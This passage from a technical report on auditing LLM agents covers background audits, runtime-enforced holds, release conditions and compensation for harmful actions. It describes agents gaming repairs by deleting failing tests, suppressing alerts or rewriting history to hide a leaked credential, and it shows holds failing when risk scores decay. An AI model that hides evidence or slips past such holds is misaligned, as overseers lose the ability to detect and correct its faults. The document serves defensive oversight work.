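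*AgentTrust* avoids much of the rereading that repeated audits involve. It divides the record into blocks, hashes each one, and compares the hashes with those from the previous audit. If the request is identical to an earlier one, it reuses the old verdict. If less than 20% of the blocks have changed and all the changes are at the end, it sends the model only the new text and a summary of the previous verdict. Otherwise the model reads everything again.

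In a simulation of 100 sessions with 50 turns each, about 89% of the audits read only new text, and the rest read the full record. This reduced the median number of tokens read per session from 749,606 to 95,865, and the mean reduction was 87.1%. The same percentage reduction would bring the invented run from 1.83 million tokens down to about 236,000, close to the number needed for a full audit after every tenth step.

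The simulation estimated tokens from character counts and did not call a language model. In its generated sessions, most new text was added to the end, as in an agent's log. The saving would be smaller in short sessions or when the agent often rewrites earlier material.

The greater uncertainty is whether the shorter audits would be as accurate. When the model receives only new text, it is instructed not to analyse the earlier material again. If the summary omits the credential because it looked routine, the next audit has no basis for flagging the sync. The summary therefore has to include unresolved facts as well as the verdict, as do the conditions that an audit saves for the gate. The assumed 3 s for a catch-up audit depends on the summary preserving those facts, which the simulation did not test.

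Prefix caching is safer because the model can still use the early steps. Model providers can store the computation for the unchanged beginning of a text and reuse it in the next request, so rereading costs less. *AgentTrust* combines prefix caching with its own cache. However, prefix caching does not shorten the auditor's reasoning, which may take most of the 20 s.

Dividing an audit among several auditors can also shorten it. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this for the reasoning traces of language models. The system arranges a trace as a graph, from its overall goal down to single operations, with links that record which parts depend on others. It sends the parts to programs, language models or people and combines their votes. If six auditors each took ten steps of the invented run and their shares took equally long, they could finish in about 3.3 s, plus the time to combine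 their verdicts, instead of 20 s.

Splitting a trajectory among several auditors would bring back the original problem, because one auditor would see step 12 and another step 15, and each step looks harmless alone. Huang and colleagues give each auditor only part of the trace to protect the model provider's proprietary reasoning. For an agent's trajectory, each auditor would also need the relevant facts from earlier parts, and some of those facts emerge only when those parts are audited. Splitting the work doesn't reduce the total, so an operator with many agents would need at least as much computing power as without the split.

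### How long a fault can stand

Between high-risk steps, the agent continues without waiting for an audit, so a fault can stand for some time. If an audit starts every k steps and takes A seconds, and a step takes s seconds, the longest time a fault can stand before a successful audit reports it is about

k + A/s steps.

With k = 10, A = 20 and s = 4, this comes to 15 steps. For example, an audit starts after step 10 and the agent introduces a fault at step 11. The next audit starts after step 20 and finishes around step 25, so the fault has gone undetected for 15 steps, counting step 11. A fault at step 20 would go undetected for only six. If faults are equally likely at every step, the average is 10.5.

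More frequent audits shorten this delay but need more computing power. An agent with its gate takes 4.2 s per step, so it starts an audit every 42 s when k is 10. A fleet of N agents therefore keeps an average of

N × A / (k × 4.2)

audits running at once. For 100 agents that is 47.6, so the operator needs at least 48 parallel auditors. The table applies the same formulas to other intervals.

| Steps between audits | Tokens read in a 60-step run | Longest a fault can stand | Minimum auditors for 100 agents |
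|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,830,000 | 6 steps | 477 |
| 5 | 390,000 | 10 steps | 96 |
| 10 | 210,000 | 15 steps | 48 |
| 20 | 120,000 | 25 steps | 24 |

Reducing the interval between audits from ten steps to one cuts the longest delay by nine steps but requires about ten times as many auditors. Most of the delay then comes from the 20 s each audit takes, so a faster auditor would help more than a shorter interval.

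In practice, 48 auditors would be too few, because they would be busy 99% of the time and a queue would form whenever several agents requested audits together. Catch-up audits need another three or four auditors and should go first, because agents are waiting for them. If a catch-up audit queued for 17 s, the agent would wait 20 s in total, as long as it would for a full audit that started immediately.

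Running full audits only before the three high-risk steps would take about 20 auditors for the same fleet and read 117,000 tokens per run. In the invented run, a fault could then go undetected for up to 20 steps, compared with 15 under background audits. Using more than twice as many auditors to shorten that limit by five steps is hard to justify. But if the agent worked for 200 steps between high-risk ones, a fault could go undetected for up to 200 steps without background audits, while the limit with them would still be 15.

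That limit assumes that the first audit to cover a fault detects it. On HINTBench's unfinished runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 40% of the faulty ones. If every audit had an independent 40% chance of finding the fault at step 11, it would take 2.5 audits on average, and the fault would stand for an average of

10 × 2.5 + 5 = 30 steps.

Later audits have more evidence, which should improve their chances of detecting an error, but an auditor that has misunderstood a step once may misunderstand it again. For auditors this unreliable, better detection would reduce the delay more than faster audits would. Doubling the detection rate to 80% would cut the average delay to 17.5 steps, while halving the audit time would cut it only to 27.5.

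Predicting violations could recover some of the lost time. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which learns from earlier runs how likely an agent's current state is to lead to a violation. In driving scenarios it gave warnings up to 15.84 s ahead without false alarms. A warning that early would come nearly four steps ahead in the invented run and could trigger an audit before the next scheduled one. The evidence comes from one study in two domains, and Dantas and colleagues rate its certainty as very low. A coding agent may also give less warning than a car, since step 11 contains no sign that the agent is about to copy a credential.

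### Working ahead in an isolated copy

An agent waiting at a barrier could use the time to work ahead, as Sherlock does while its verifier runs. This work must not take effect before the verdict, so the agent has to do it in a copy the system can discard.

*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to hide the time that an agent's tools take. Normally the model writes a request, waits for the tool's output, then writes the next request. If request i takes Dᵢ to write and Tᵢ to carry out, the run takes Σ(Dᵢ + Tᵢ). Their system overlaps the writing with the tool runs. While the model writes a request, the system predicts likely tool calls and runs them in separate copies of the file system. While a tool runs, a small model predicts its output, and the agent continues from the prediction.

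The system keeps a guess only if it is exactly right. A predicted tool call must match the real one, including its arguments, and the copy must have started from the current version of the files. A predicted output must match the real output byte for byte. The system discards all other guesses and proceeds normally, so wrong guesses use computing power but do not change the result.

The researchers tested this by replaying recorded runs of command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. The average time fell by 11.8% when the agent's model took 20 ms per token and by 32.5% when it took 1 ms. The reduction was larger with the faster model because tools took up a larger share of the total time. Most of the benefit came from very slow runs. At 10 ms per token, the median run fell from 229 s to 204 s, while the 99th percentile fell from 7,780 s to 4,449 s. Because 17% of the tool calls accounted for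 97% of tool time, a few good guesses could save a lot of time.

Chen and colleagues did not try this with audits, but an audit's verdict should be easier to guess than a tool call. Their action predictor was right only 11% of the time with one guess, whereas most audits of ordinary work should pass. If an audit passes with probability p, takes w seconds, and leaves the agent with r seconds of work that it can do in a copy, the expected saving is

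p × min(w, r).

With p = 0.95 and at least 20 s of such work at each barrier, this would save 57 s across three full audits, cutting the task from 312 s to 255 s. That is slightly less than the task takes with background and catch-up audits. If the operator already uses catch-up audits, only 9 s of waiting remain to hide.

External effects limit how much of this work is possible. AOSPEC runs an action in advance only if it can isolate the effects, and its implementation handles only changes to files. The agent therefore cannot run the public push at step 20 in advance, because a push to the real repository is public at once. It could assume the push will succeed and continue, but only until it needed the server's reply. At step 60, it could build the release in the copy and leave only the upload for after the verdict. The copy would also need to have no network access, or a step meant to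 be provisional could send the credential out.

The database change at step 40 is a harder case. The agent could rehearse it on a copy of the database, but AOSPEC's rule would accept the result only if the original had not changed in the meantime. A busy production database changes constantly, so the system would discard nearly every rehearsal. A predicate guard, which checks only the facts that make the change safe, would allow harmless updates, but the agent would then have to run the change again on the live database. The rehearsal could still reveal an error early.

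An auditing system can also simulate an action's effects without carrying it out. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents Sentinel, which keeps a graph of an organisation's people, documents, projects and access rights. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel adds the expected effects to a temporary copy of the graph and checks the copy against seven rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. Because it only simulates the action, it can check an email or a public push as easily as a local edit.

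In one example, an agent reads a document meant for partners, then a confidential financial report, and prepares to email a summary of both to a partner. Sentinel records which documents the agent has read. It adds a link from each document to the proposed email's recipient, finds that the financial report must stay inside the company, and blocks the email.

The check takes less than 1 ms on a graph of about 100 nodes. Its time depends on how many changes an action makes to the graph, and hardly on the size of the organisation. But each email adds a link for every document read so far, so checks become slower in sessions with a lot of reading.

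Wu and Gong tested Sentinel on completed runs by five models. It caught 267 of 304 violations and wrongly blocked 5 of 295 safe runs. A filter that searched only the visible content caught 122 of the violations. Sentinel made the same decisions when it processed the calls in order, as a live system would, but Wu and Gong did not test how an agent responds after a block.

Sentinel could stop the sync at step 15 before it ran, earlier than any audit in the invented run, if its graph contained the mirror's access list, the credential's sensitivity, and the fact that step 12 had copied the credential into the branch. That last fact is hard to obtain because Sentinel detects copied text mainly by dollar amounts and specific percentages. Even with complete information about the test organisation, it missed 12% of the violations, mostly because its rules did not cover unusual cases. The check takes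 almost no time, but someone has to keep the graph up to date. If nobody had recorded the contractor's access to the mirror, Sentinel would allow the sync.

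## How a failed audit blocks further high-risk steps

In the hypothetical run, the audit of steps 11 to 19 fails while the public push is pending at step 20. A failed audit is useful only if it changes what the agent can do next, so the push stays on hold until someone proves that the fault is repaired or shows that the auditor was wrong.

### The states of a run

| State | Situation | High-risk steps | What moves the run on |
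|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Audits have covered every completed step | Run if the gate allows them | The agent completes another step: pending |
| Pending | Some completed steps await an audit | Wait at the barrier | A pass: clear. A failure: held |
| Held | An audit has failed | The runtime refuses them | A repair starts: under repair. A person overturns the finding: released |
| Under repair | Someone is fixing the fault | Only approved repair steps run | The repair meets the release condition: released. It falls short: held |
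| Released | The finding is closed | The agent must propose them again | The barrier applies as before: clear or pending |

A run can have several faults, so the runtime should keep a list of open findings, one for each fault an audit has reported. The hold stays in force until the list is empty. A later audit that passes doesn't remove a finding, because otherwise an auditor that missed the credential could overrule one that found it.

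```
When an audit fails:
    add its finding f to open

Before a high-risk step that the gate has allowed:
    if open is empty, apply the barrier as usual
    else if the step is an approved repair for a finding in open, run it
    else refuse it and name the finding

To close finding f, either
    accept a person's recorded decision that f was wrong
or require all of these:
    the evidence that f's release condition names
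    an intact copy of the evidence behind f
    a pass from a fresh audit that covers the repair
then remove f from open and cancel any earlier approvals
```

*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) handles a second fault during a repair in much the same way. The system treats every change that a language model proposes as untrusted until it passes fixed rules. If something else breaks during a repair, the system adds the new failure to a pending set, and the next proposed repair has to account for the whole set. When Chang and Geng interrupted repairs in 12 test scenarios, the system rejected all 12 outdated repairs, and the final repairs accounted for every pending failure.

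Time alone should never end a hold. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, tested what happens when it does. Their system, LoopHarness, supervises agents that work through many tasks unattended. After each round i, it updates a risk score

Rᵢ = max(rᵢ, γRᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is the risk it found in that round and γ is the fraction of the old score that carries over. In the test, a warning sign raised the score to 0.8, and a gate refused a certain task while the score was 0.5 or more. With γ = 0.7, the score fell to 0.56 after one quiet round and 0.39 after two, so the gate reopened although nobody had fixed anything. The task that it should have stopped then went through in 97% of runs. With γ = 1, the score stayed at 0.8 and the task never went through. LoopHarness therefore fixes γ at 1 once a rule detects a definite breach, such as tampering with the agent's memory.

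Wu and colleagues limit what can raise the lasting score. A reviewing model's uncertainty can trigger a closer check in the same round but has no effect on later rounds. The same applies to an authorised deletion, which is serious but isn't a sign that anything has gone wrong. This reasoning also supports leaving the run pending after an undecided audit, as the scheduler does.

### Why the runtime has to enforce the hold

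The simplest hold would be a message telling the agent to stop, and there is some evidence that agents obey such messages. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 customer-service cases each, with one version of each case in which the user approved the proposed action and one in which the user rejected it. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions, even though no software would have blocked them. However, the conversations were short, with at most 18 turns after the starting point, and the models received the full history.

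A hold may have to last much longer, but the message can disappear when the surrounding software summarises a long history, as users' constraints often do. It also disappears if someone starts a new session without it.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with enforcement more directly, testing six models on 580 scenarios such as managing a calendar or answering customers. Software that checked each tool call before it ran improved the models' scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points more than safety instructions in the prompt did. The software also told the agent how to correct a call, so not all of the gain came from blocking.

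In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) define verification as requiring a verdict from a component other than the one that did the work. A controller, which is ordinary program code, must then enforce that verdict instead of passing it to the agent as advice.

To enforce a hold, the runtime should therefore keep the list of findings and the means to carry out high-risk steps. If only the runtime has the password for the public repository, the agent cannot push during a hold, whatever it writes. The hold should also apply to the branch, so that a user who restarts the agent doesn't accidentally clear the hold. LoopHarness similarly carries its risk score and the agent's privilege level from round to round, and doesn't reset them when it rolls back the agent's memory.

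Code can fail to enforce a decision too. Deng and colleagues replayed 59 public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating tasks, and chose "Reject" at the approval step. Four carried out the action anyway (6.8%, 95% confidence interval 2.7% to 16.2%). Three of them never checked the answer before sending a customer a response, queueing a video for production or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch recorded the status as "Approved".

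All four workflows contained an approval step, so confirming that the step existed would not have revealed the fault. Deng and colleagues selected workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, and they warn that the result doesn't estimate how common the problem is. The result is still a good reason to test a hold before relying on it, for example by failing an audit on purpose and then trying to push to a dummy repository.

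Many agent systems may have nowhere to enforce such a verdict. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) examined 11 agent products and one benchmark. Only two of the 12, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and the OSWorld benchmark, had a documented gate that requires evidence, such as a test run, before a task is accepted as finished. Some of the others may have undocumented gates. Even such a gate does less than a hold on the next high-risk step, because it comes at the end of the task, after the agent has pushed the branch and changed the database.

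### What the agent may still do

A hold on every high-risk step would also block repairs such as revoking the credential, so the operator needs a short list of exceptions, like the one for audit timeouts.

| Action during the hold | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read files, logs and access lists | Yes | Someone has to find out what happened |
| Edit files and run local tests | Yes, once the runtime has saved the flagged files | The edits stay in the workspace |
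| Revoke the old credential | Yes, if the operator approved this kind of action in advance | It reduces the contractor's access |
| Delete the branch from the mirror | Only with specific approval | It could destroy the record of who downloaded the file |
| Sync the branch to the mirror again | No | It would repeat the fault |
| Push, change the database or publish | No | These are the steps the hold exists to stop |

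The finding identifies the branch and the mirror, so the runtime can refuse any action that sends that branch to that mirror, including another sync. Refusing another sync closes part of the gap left by the gate's low-risk rating.

LoopHarness restricts agents more broadly. It has five privilege levels and lowers the agent's level as the risk score rises, until the agent can only read. That works if a person will do the repair, but a read-only agent could not itself remove the credential from the configuration file.

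### The release condition

A release condition has to specify what evidence will end the hold and who or what checks it. For the leaked credential, it might look like this:

| Problem | Evidence of repair | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor has a working credential | A login with the old credential fails | A script run by the credential service |
| Someone may have used it | The service's access log from step 15 until revocation | A member of the security team |
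| The branch contains the credential | A scan of every version in the branch's history finds nothing | A secret scanner |
| The mirror has a copy | A scan of the mirror finds nothing | A script with access to the mirror |
| The agent's notes describe the branch as clean | The corrected notes | The fresh audit |

The agent can gather this evidence but should not decide whether it is sufficient. In a pilot by Chang and Geng, four language models proposed 40 responses to disruptions in the middle of a task. Mnemosyne's fixed rules accepted 24 and rejected 16, including some that would have changed more than the limit allowed.

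The fresh audit must cover the repair as well as the original fault, because the repair's own steps can go wrong. The audit should preferably use a different model from the agent. Afoud and Wu used the same small model as agent and judge, and they attribute the judge's weak results to the blind spots the two shared. Fixed checks, such as testing whether an answer had the right type, produced eight of the nine successful corrections. The pilot had only 47 runs, and its checked agents also had safeguards against endless repetition, which may explain much of their advantage over unchecked ones. Even so, the result supports using evidence that ordinary code can test, such as a failed login.

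An agent can also make a problem appear solved by removing the signs of it. Rewriting the branch's history, for example, would remove the credential along with the proof that it was ever there. Mnemosyne has a rule against this. If evidence E of a failure F triggered a repair, the system accepts the repair only if

F is resolved, or E remains available.

If the system can establish neither, it rejects the repair or refers it to a person.

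Chang and Geng tested the rule with repairs that deleted a failing test, suppressed an alert or otherwise hid the problem. Two systems without the rule each accepted 20 such repairs. Mnemosyne accepted none of them and accepted all eight valid repairs. Chang and Geng designed Mnemosyne to enforce this rule, so the test mainly confirms that it works as intended.

The rule determines which repairs may go ahead, but it is too weak to determine when a hold should end. Because of the "or", a repair that fixes nothing can pass as long as it leaves the evidence alone. A hold should end only when someone has resolved the fault and the evidence still exists. Keeping the evidence even after a successful repair lets a later auditor check whether the repair worked.

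The runtime should also cancel approvals granted before the hold, because circumstances may have changed. Deng and colleagues tested Agno, a framework for building agents, with a bank transfer that the user had approved on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. While the transfer was paused, another payment spent part of the money. When the run resumed, the agent made the transfer anyway, in all four such cases with each of three models. Once the hold is released, the agent should therefore propose the push again and send it through the gate and the barrier like any new step.

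### Published ways to make a verdict binding

Several published systems restrict an agent after a bad verdict. Of these, the architecture proposed in *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) is the closest in timing to a background audit. Small "audit agents" read a signed log while the main agent works and compute a score from rules, a classifier and a comparison with the task's goals. If the score falls too low, a controller can block tools, pause the agent or switch it to a safe mode. The system can also demand an explanation from the agent, but Gupta does not specify a repair that would end the restriction.

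In tests on 150 episodes, Gupta's results table gives an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation and another 9.2 seconds to deal with it. At 4.2 seconds per step, the agent in the invented run would complete five more steps in those 21.1 seconds. But the paper's text differs from the table, giving about six seconds to deal with a violation and a false-alarm rate below 7% instead of 9%, so these results need confirmation.

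| System | What triggers the restriction | Restriction | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta's audit agents | A low score for recent behaviour | Blocked tools, a pause or safe mode | No condition given |
| Wu and colleagues' LoopHarness | Accumulated risk, or a spent budget | Fewer privileges, then a halt and a referral to the operator | No way to clear a permanent risk score |
| Afoud and Wu's VReAct | A rejected plan, step or answer | A limited number of retries, then the agent declines the task | A retry passes |
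| Naik and colleagues' guardrails | A faulty tool call | Feedback and limited retries, then a permanent block and an alert to a person | A corrected call passes |
| Chang and Geng's Mnemosyne | A broken rule or a disruption | Limited rounds of repair, then a return to the last sound state | A repair passes the rules |

LoopHarness's budget is useful because it limits harm even if the model that reviews actions fails. Suppose that the operator allows B irreversible actions that break a written rule, and that at most m irreversible actions can run in a round. However long the agent works, no more than

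B + m − 1

rule-breaking actions can take place. The limit doesn't cover harmful actions that comply with every written rule. Those still depend on a model to notice them.

VReAct and Naik and colleagues' guardrails both limit retries, so an agent cannot dispute a failed check forever. When the retries run out, Naik and colleagues' guardrails send a person the whole interaction and all the feedback so far. Naik and colleagues report that their guardrails turned 19.9% of failures into successes and disrupted only 0.5% of correct runs. These guardrails check one call at a time for missing arguments, skipped tools and needless calls. They would not find a leaked credential, and an audit of a whole history may not achieve such a low false-alarm rate.

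### False alarms

Because faults are rare, most holds could be false alarms, as in the earlier estimate for whole runs. Suppose that audits cover 10,000 windows, each containing the steps since the previous audit, and that 1% of the windows contain a fault. An auditor that detects 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound windows produces

0.90 × 100 = 90 true holds and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones.

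Only 15% of the 585 holds are justified, and ten faults go unnoticed. These results are better than most of those measured for unfinished runs.

A 60-step run with an audit every ten steps has six windows, so about 26% of entirely sound runs would have at least one false hold if the errors were independent. The fleet of 100 agents described earlier would complete 10,000 windows in about 70 minutes. If a person needed five minutes to review each hold, reviewing all the holds from that period would take nearly 49 hours.

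A false hold may cause no delay if it ends before the next high-risk step. In the invented run, these steps are about 84 seconds apart. But if an audit fails while a high-risk step is already waiting at the barrier, the hold delays that step.

Several methods could reduce the burden, though no published test has measured them for this design. One is to run a second audit as soon as the first fails and keep the hold in place until the second is finished. A person then needs to examine only the cases that fail both audits.

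| Arrangement | True holds left | False holds left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two audits with independent errors | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Two audits, the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | 81 | 248 | 25% |

The second audit dismisses nine real faults, so the number missed rises from 10 to 19. It is also much less effective if both auditors make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model probably would. It would help if the second auditor were a different model or had access to more evidence. For a suspected leak, it could test whether the string in the file is a live credential or a placeholder.

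The runtime could also match the hold to the strength of the evidence. After the first failed audit, it could block only the steps that involve the object named in the finding, then extend the hold to all high-risk steps if the second audit agrees. An unconfirmed finding about the credential would stop the public push and the release but not the database change. This relies on knowing what the fault affects, because the database change should also wait if the leaked credential gives access to the production database.

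A person must also be able to overturn the finding on appeal. That person should receive the finding and the steps it cites, and the runtime should record their decision. An operator could use these records to measure how often the auditor is wrong in practice.

People's attention is limited, however. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first C reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. On review number ℓ, the chance of recognising a dangerous action is

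r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 50, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous actions through. The best policy sent 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed this pattern of reviewer fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the result illustrates the problem but is not a basis for setting a limit for real reviewers.

By the same formula, a second independent audit could help a reviewer confirm more real faults, even though the audit itself misses some. A reviewer who went through all 585 holds without a break would recognise a real fault about 30% of the time on average, and so confirm about 27 of the 90. If the second audit reduced the holds to 106, the average would rise to 72%, and the reviewer would confirm about 59 of the 81 real faults that remained.

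Reviewers may also disagree. Turan had an LLM play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and asked each to label 125 actions by coding agents. Their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' κ = 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one considered 45 safe. A question such as "Does the old credential still work?" leaves less room for disagreement than "Is it safe to continue?"

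### Deadlock and stopping midway

If nobody can lift a hold, the agent is deadlocked. When Wu and colleagues tested LoopHarness with a permanent risk score and no authorised way to clear it, the rate of full goal completion fell to 0%. They conclude that clearance should be explicit, authenticated and limited in scope. They also warn that a system that stops and calls for help becomes unavailable if nobody is there to respond. An operator can set a timer that alerts a second person when a hold goes unanswered, but the timer should not lift the hold.

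A deadlock can also come from a release condition that is impossible to meet. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, a judge rejected all five plans it reviewed because they did not guarantee that a later search would return the right thing. Rewriting the plans was useless because no plan could guarantee that. Proving that the contractor never copied the credential would be equally impossible, but proof that the old credential no longer works is obtainable and more useful.

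Some repairs will keep failing, so the number of attempts needs a limit. Mnemosyne returns to its last sound state when it reaches the limit. That isn't enough when information has left the company, so if the attempts to repair such a fault run out, a named person with the authority to decide has to either accept the remaining risk or end the run.

Stopping an agent can itself do harm, even after the hold ends. In pause-and-resume tests by Deng and colleagues, CrewAI, another framework for building agents, recorded the user's approval in all 672 cases but did not carry out the approved action in 336 of them. After the researchers corrected how the framework restores paused work, it carried out all 672. A runtime that lifts a hold should therefore give the agent a list of the refused steps and later check which ones the agent completed or deliberately dropped.

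A hold is most dangerous in the middle of a group of linked actions. Suppose the database change at step 40 consists of three actions: adding a new column, copying the data into it and switching the application to it. If a hold begins after the copy, new orders may still go into the old column, and the two columns will gradually diverge. The runtime should treat such a group as one high-risk step, with the barrier before its first action and a tested way to reverse it. If an audit fails while the group is running and the finding concerns the database change itself, the agent should reverse the group. Otherwise, the agent can complete the group and then stop.

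## Undoing, compensating for and correcting what the agent did

When the audit fails in the invented run, the live credential is in the branch's history, on the mirror and possibly on a contractor's computer. Deleting it from the configuration file removes it only from the newest version of the branch. The other copies need different repairs, and some of the damage may be permanent.

### Four kinds of repair

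Repairs differ in how much of the earlier state they bring back. The table lists them from the strongest to the weakest.

| Repair | What it does | Example | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot | Returns everything in the snapshot to an earlier state | Return the workspace to its state after step 11 | Every effect outside the workspace |
| Run an inverse operation | Reverses one action and keeps later work | Remove the credential from the branch | Copies made in the meantime |
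| Compensate | Offsets the effect with a new action | Replace the credential and revoke the old one | Whatever happened before the new action |
| Disclose and hand over | Gives a person the facts needed to limit the harm | Tell the owners of any data that the contractor opened | The effect itself |

Restoring a snapshot is simple because nobody has to work out what the agent changed, but it discards good work along with bad. Returning to step 11 would also erase six ordinary steps. Restoring can also cause new harm. *Always-On Agents* describes agents that resume from a restored checkpoint and send a slightly different version of a request they have already sent. The receiving service treats it as new, so a payment can go out twice. To prevent this, the runtime should record irreversible effects outside the snapshot and give the agent the recorded result when it reaches that point again.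 The log and the open findings should also be kept outside the snapshot, or restoring it would erase the hold.

An inverse operation is more precise. If s is the state before action a, and a(s) is the state after it, the inverse a⁻¹ satisfies

a⁻¹(a(s)) = s.

By the time an audit fails, the agent has usually done other work, b. The inverse then has to produce the state that b alone would have produced:

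a⁻¹(b(a(s))) = b(s).

This works only if b did not use or overwrite what a changed. For example, dropping a database column is the inverse of adding it, but once new orders have filled the column, dropping it deletes the data they stored there.

Compensation aims for a state that is acceptable to the people affected, rather than trying to recover s. A refund returns the money from a mistaken payment, but both transfers stay in the account history and the bank may keep a fee. Someone therefore has to decide, before an agent runs, which outcomes would be acceptable and which actions would achieve them.

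*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) builds this decision into the plan. Every step has one of five labels: no effect, reversible, compensable, irreversible but possible to hold back, or irreversible as soon as the tool returns. A step with any effect needs either a compensating action or a gate. The labels depend on the judgement of the people who write them. If someone labelled the sync at step 15 "reversible" because a command can delete the branch from the mirror, the plan would not account for the contractor's copy.

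A policy engine can also include rollback among its responses. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, adds six responses to the usual "allow" and "deny": pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll back an effect that has already happened. Tallam's prototype covers only the core of the policy engine, which makes each decision in a few microseconds. That figure does not measure how long a rollback takes or whether it works, and Tallam leaves a test of the full system on a live agent benchmark to later work.

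### Effects that have no inverse

A company cannot undo an email once someone has read it. Deleting the message from the server doesn't make the reader forget it or remove the copies they have forwarded. Every disclosure has this problem, because the company cannot know where all the copies are and so cannot delete them all.

A leaked credential is one of the easier disclosures to compensate for, because once the server rejects it, every copy is useless, including copies that nobody knows about. If an agent sends a customer's medical history to the wrong person, the company can tell the customer, ask the recipient to delete it and try to prevent further sharing, but it cannot disable the copies, and the information remains sensitive.

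Whether compensation works can therefore depend on the leaked data as well as the action that leaked it. The same sync to the mirror would be fairly easy to repair if the branch held a credential, but nearly impossible to repair if it held medical records. A gate that labels the tool "compensable" without checking the data would be wrong in the case of the medical records.

### Sagas and the order of repair

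Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987. It splits a long database transaction into short ones that each take effect at once. Each short transaction Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ, and if Tⱼ fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁.

The order of repair matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. To reverse the database change at step 40, for example, the repair must switch the application back before dropping the new column, or the application will fail when it tries to read the deleted data. When a run has branches, the system builds a dependency graph of the actions and compensates for each action only after compensating for every action that depends on it. Independent actions can go in any order.

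When a step in a saga fails, every step before it is a candidate for compensation. In the invented run, by contrast, every tool call succeeded, and the audit found a fault at step 12 after seven more steps had finished. The repair should therefore cover only step 12 and the steps that depend on it, chiefly the sync at step 15. Identifying those steps requires a correct dependency graph. If the graph omitted the link between the file and the sync, the repair would clean the branch but leave the mirror unchanged.

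### SagaLLM

Before building Mnemosyne, Chang and Geng (2025) applied sagas to teams of LLM agents in *SagaLLM*. In their main example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the second hotel booking fails, the system cancels the train, the first hotel and the outbound flight, in that order, then replans the affected part of the trip. Cancelling the flight may incur a fee, so the cancellation is compensation rather than a true inverse.

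SagaLLM stores each operation's inputs, outputs and dependencies outside the model. Cancelling a booking, for example, requires the booking number, which may have dropped out of the model's context many steps earlier. Separate validation agents check that a new plan still obeys the original constraints. In one test, each of these agents had less than 1,000 tokens of context.

Chang and Geng tested the idea in March 2025 on four planning problems from REALM-Bench, a benchmark of scheduling and logistics tasks. In one problem, friends have to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and at 1 p.m. an accident triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1 planned as if earlier events had not happened. Its new plan sent a driver to the airport shortly after 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. GPT-o1 found a workable plan, and Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM handled the alert correctly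 by keeping a record of everyone's position.

This illustrates why a repair needs a record outside the model, but it is weak evidence that SagaLLM can repair real effects. The problems involved changes to schedules, not actual bookings, and Chang and Geng describe individual plans without reporting success rates. The models are also well over a year old.

### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, take the repair out of the model's hands as far as they can. Their software intercepts every tool call and records it in a persistent log. When a call fails, RAC goes through up to four stages:

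1. It retries the call, with pauses, if the error looks temporary.
2. It asks an LLM to find another tool that could do the job.
3. If neither works, it rebuilds the order of events from the log and runs a compensating action for each completed call, starting with the last.
4. It adds a report of the failure and the repair to the agent's context.

In RAC, a developer can specify which tool reverses another, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", or the tool's description can include this. Otherwise RAC uses an LLM to identify the reversing tool, as it did in most of the published tests.

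Tests on two benchmarks, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared RAC with SagaLLM and with ordinary agents. On simulated customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both had success rates of 97% to 100%, but the benchmark counts handing a task to a person as a success if the agent leaves no unwanted effects. On the telecom tasks, where the benchmark also measures completion, RAC completed 99% and SagaLLM completed 2%. RAC used 176,000 tokens per telecom task, and SagaLLM used 100,000.

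Perera and colleagues then wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. Each system attempted each task three times.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent instructed to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail briefly | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
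| Book three flights, where the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Only the flight task really tests compensation, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. In the scheduling tasks, RAC recorded no compensations with its default settings. On the flight task it recorded 15, far more than the two required, which suggests that the agent repeatedly booked and cancelled flights. When the researchers repeated this task with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four systems failed all three attempts.

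SagaLLM's results also need caution because the published code did not run as supplied, and Perera and colleagues had to modify it. In one extra test with no limits on tokens or planning rounds, the modified version replanned ten times, used five million tokens and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped without succeeding.

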